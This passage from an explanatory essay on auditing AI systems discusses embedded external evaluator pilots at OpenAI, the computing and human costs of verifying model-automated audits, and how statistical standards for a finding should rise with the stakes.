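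OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six for four months, with "scoped rules of access" and the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

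Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some of the most severe risks can arise long before release. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right for causal claims. To find out whether a change in training caused a behaviour, an evaluator has to compare models trained with and without the change, and normally only the developer has both.

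An evaluator who needs to settle causal claims should ask specifically for the right to edit inputs and rerun the model, since permission to read a company's internal results may not include it.

### Whether checking uses up the saving

An obvious objection is that people hand audits to models to save money, and checking everything would use up the saving.

A CHIVE investigation cost about $2, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judge model. Karvonen and colleagues used five judgements per investigation but think one would probably be enough, which would save about $0.60. These figures exclude the cost of running the target, because the researchers ran it on their own machines.

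Running the refund chatbot accounts for most of the cost. If it costs the same as Claude Opus did in that work, $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $25 per million of output, each answer costs 2.25 cents with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 500. The 300 answers in the rerun then cost $6.75, and the 600 answers to fresh conversations cost $13.50. Grading all 900 adds about $3, for a total of roughly $23.

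That is about twelve times the cost of a CHIVE investigation, so the objection is correct if one counts only computing costs. But $23 is less than the cost of an hour of an analyst's time, and an analyst doing the whole audit by hand would need the same reruns. The objection is much stronger for agents, because if one run costs $2, then 900 runs cost $1,800, and few findings are worth that much.

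Checking reports with a program can also save people time. Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 of Astra's reported problems, and 434 passed. If a person needs five minutes per report, reading all of them takes about 91 hours, and reading only those that passed takes 36. Each audit took the model a median of 16 minutes. The filter also rejects some true findings, such as those that held for some patients but not on average, so it is better to set the failed reports aside than to delete them.

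Most findings don't need a full check. Rewriting and labelling will resolve some, and others won't affect any decision. If a report has twenty findings and the company would act on four, it needs to rerun only four contrasts.

### Raising the standard with the stakes

How much evidence to require depends on what happens if the finding is wrong. One reasonable scale, using the fall from 60% to 40% as the example, is this:

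| What depends on the finding | What to require |
|---|---|
| A developer tries a change that is easy to undo | Steps 1 to 4, then a measurement after the change |
| A company changes a product that people use | All nine steps, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (95 answers per version) |
| Someone blames a supplier, or makes a change that can't be undone | All nine steps, with an outside reviewer, a public plan, a 1% false-positive rate and 95% power (214 answers per version) |

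The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the error the test is designed to avoid should certainly depend on the stakes. A false finding should be the main worry for a company about to blame a supplier. If the company is about to declare a chatbot safe, it should worry most about missing a real effect, and a result that "wasn't significant" is very weak evidence of safety. The auditor's original 30 answers per version showed no significant difference, yet they were compatible with a 42-point effect.

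To rule out the instruction as a meaningful cause, the company would have to show that any effect is too small to matter. Suppose it sets the limit at 10 percentage points in either direction. If the true effect is zero and the chatbot makes forbidden promises about 60% of the time, the company needs about 505 answers per version for an 80% chance that the confidence interval stays within the limit. That is more than five times as many answers as it needs to detect a 20-point fall.
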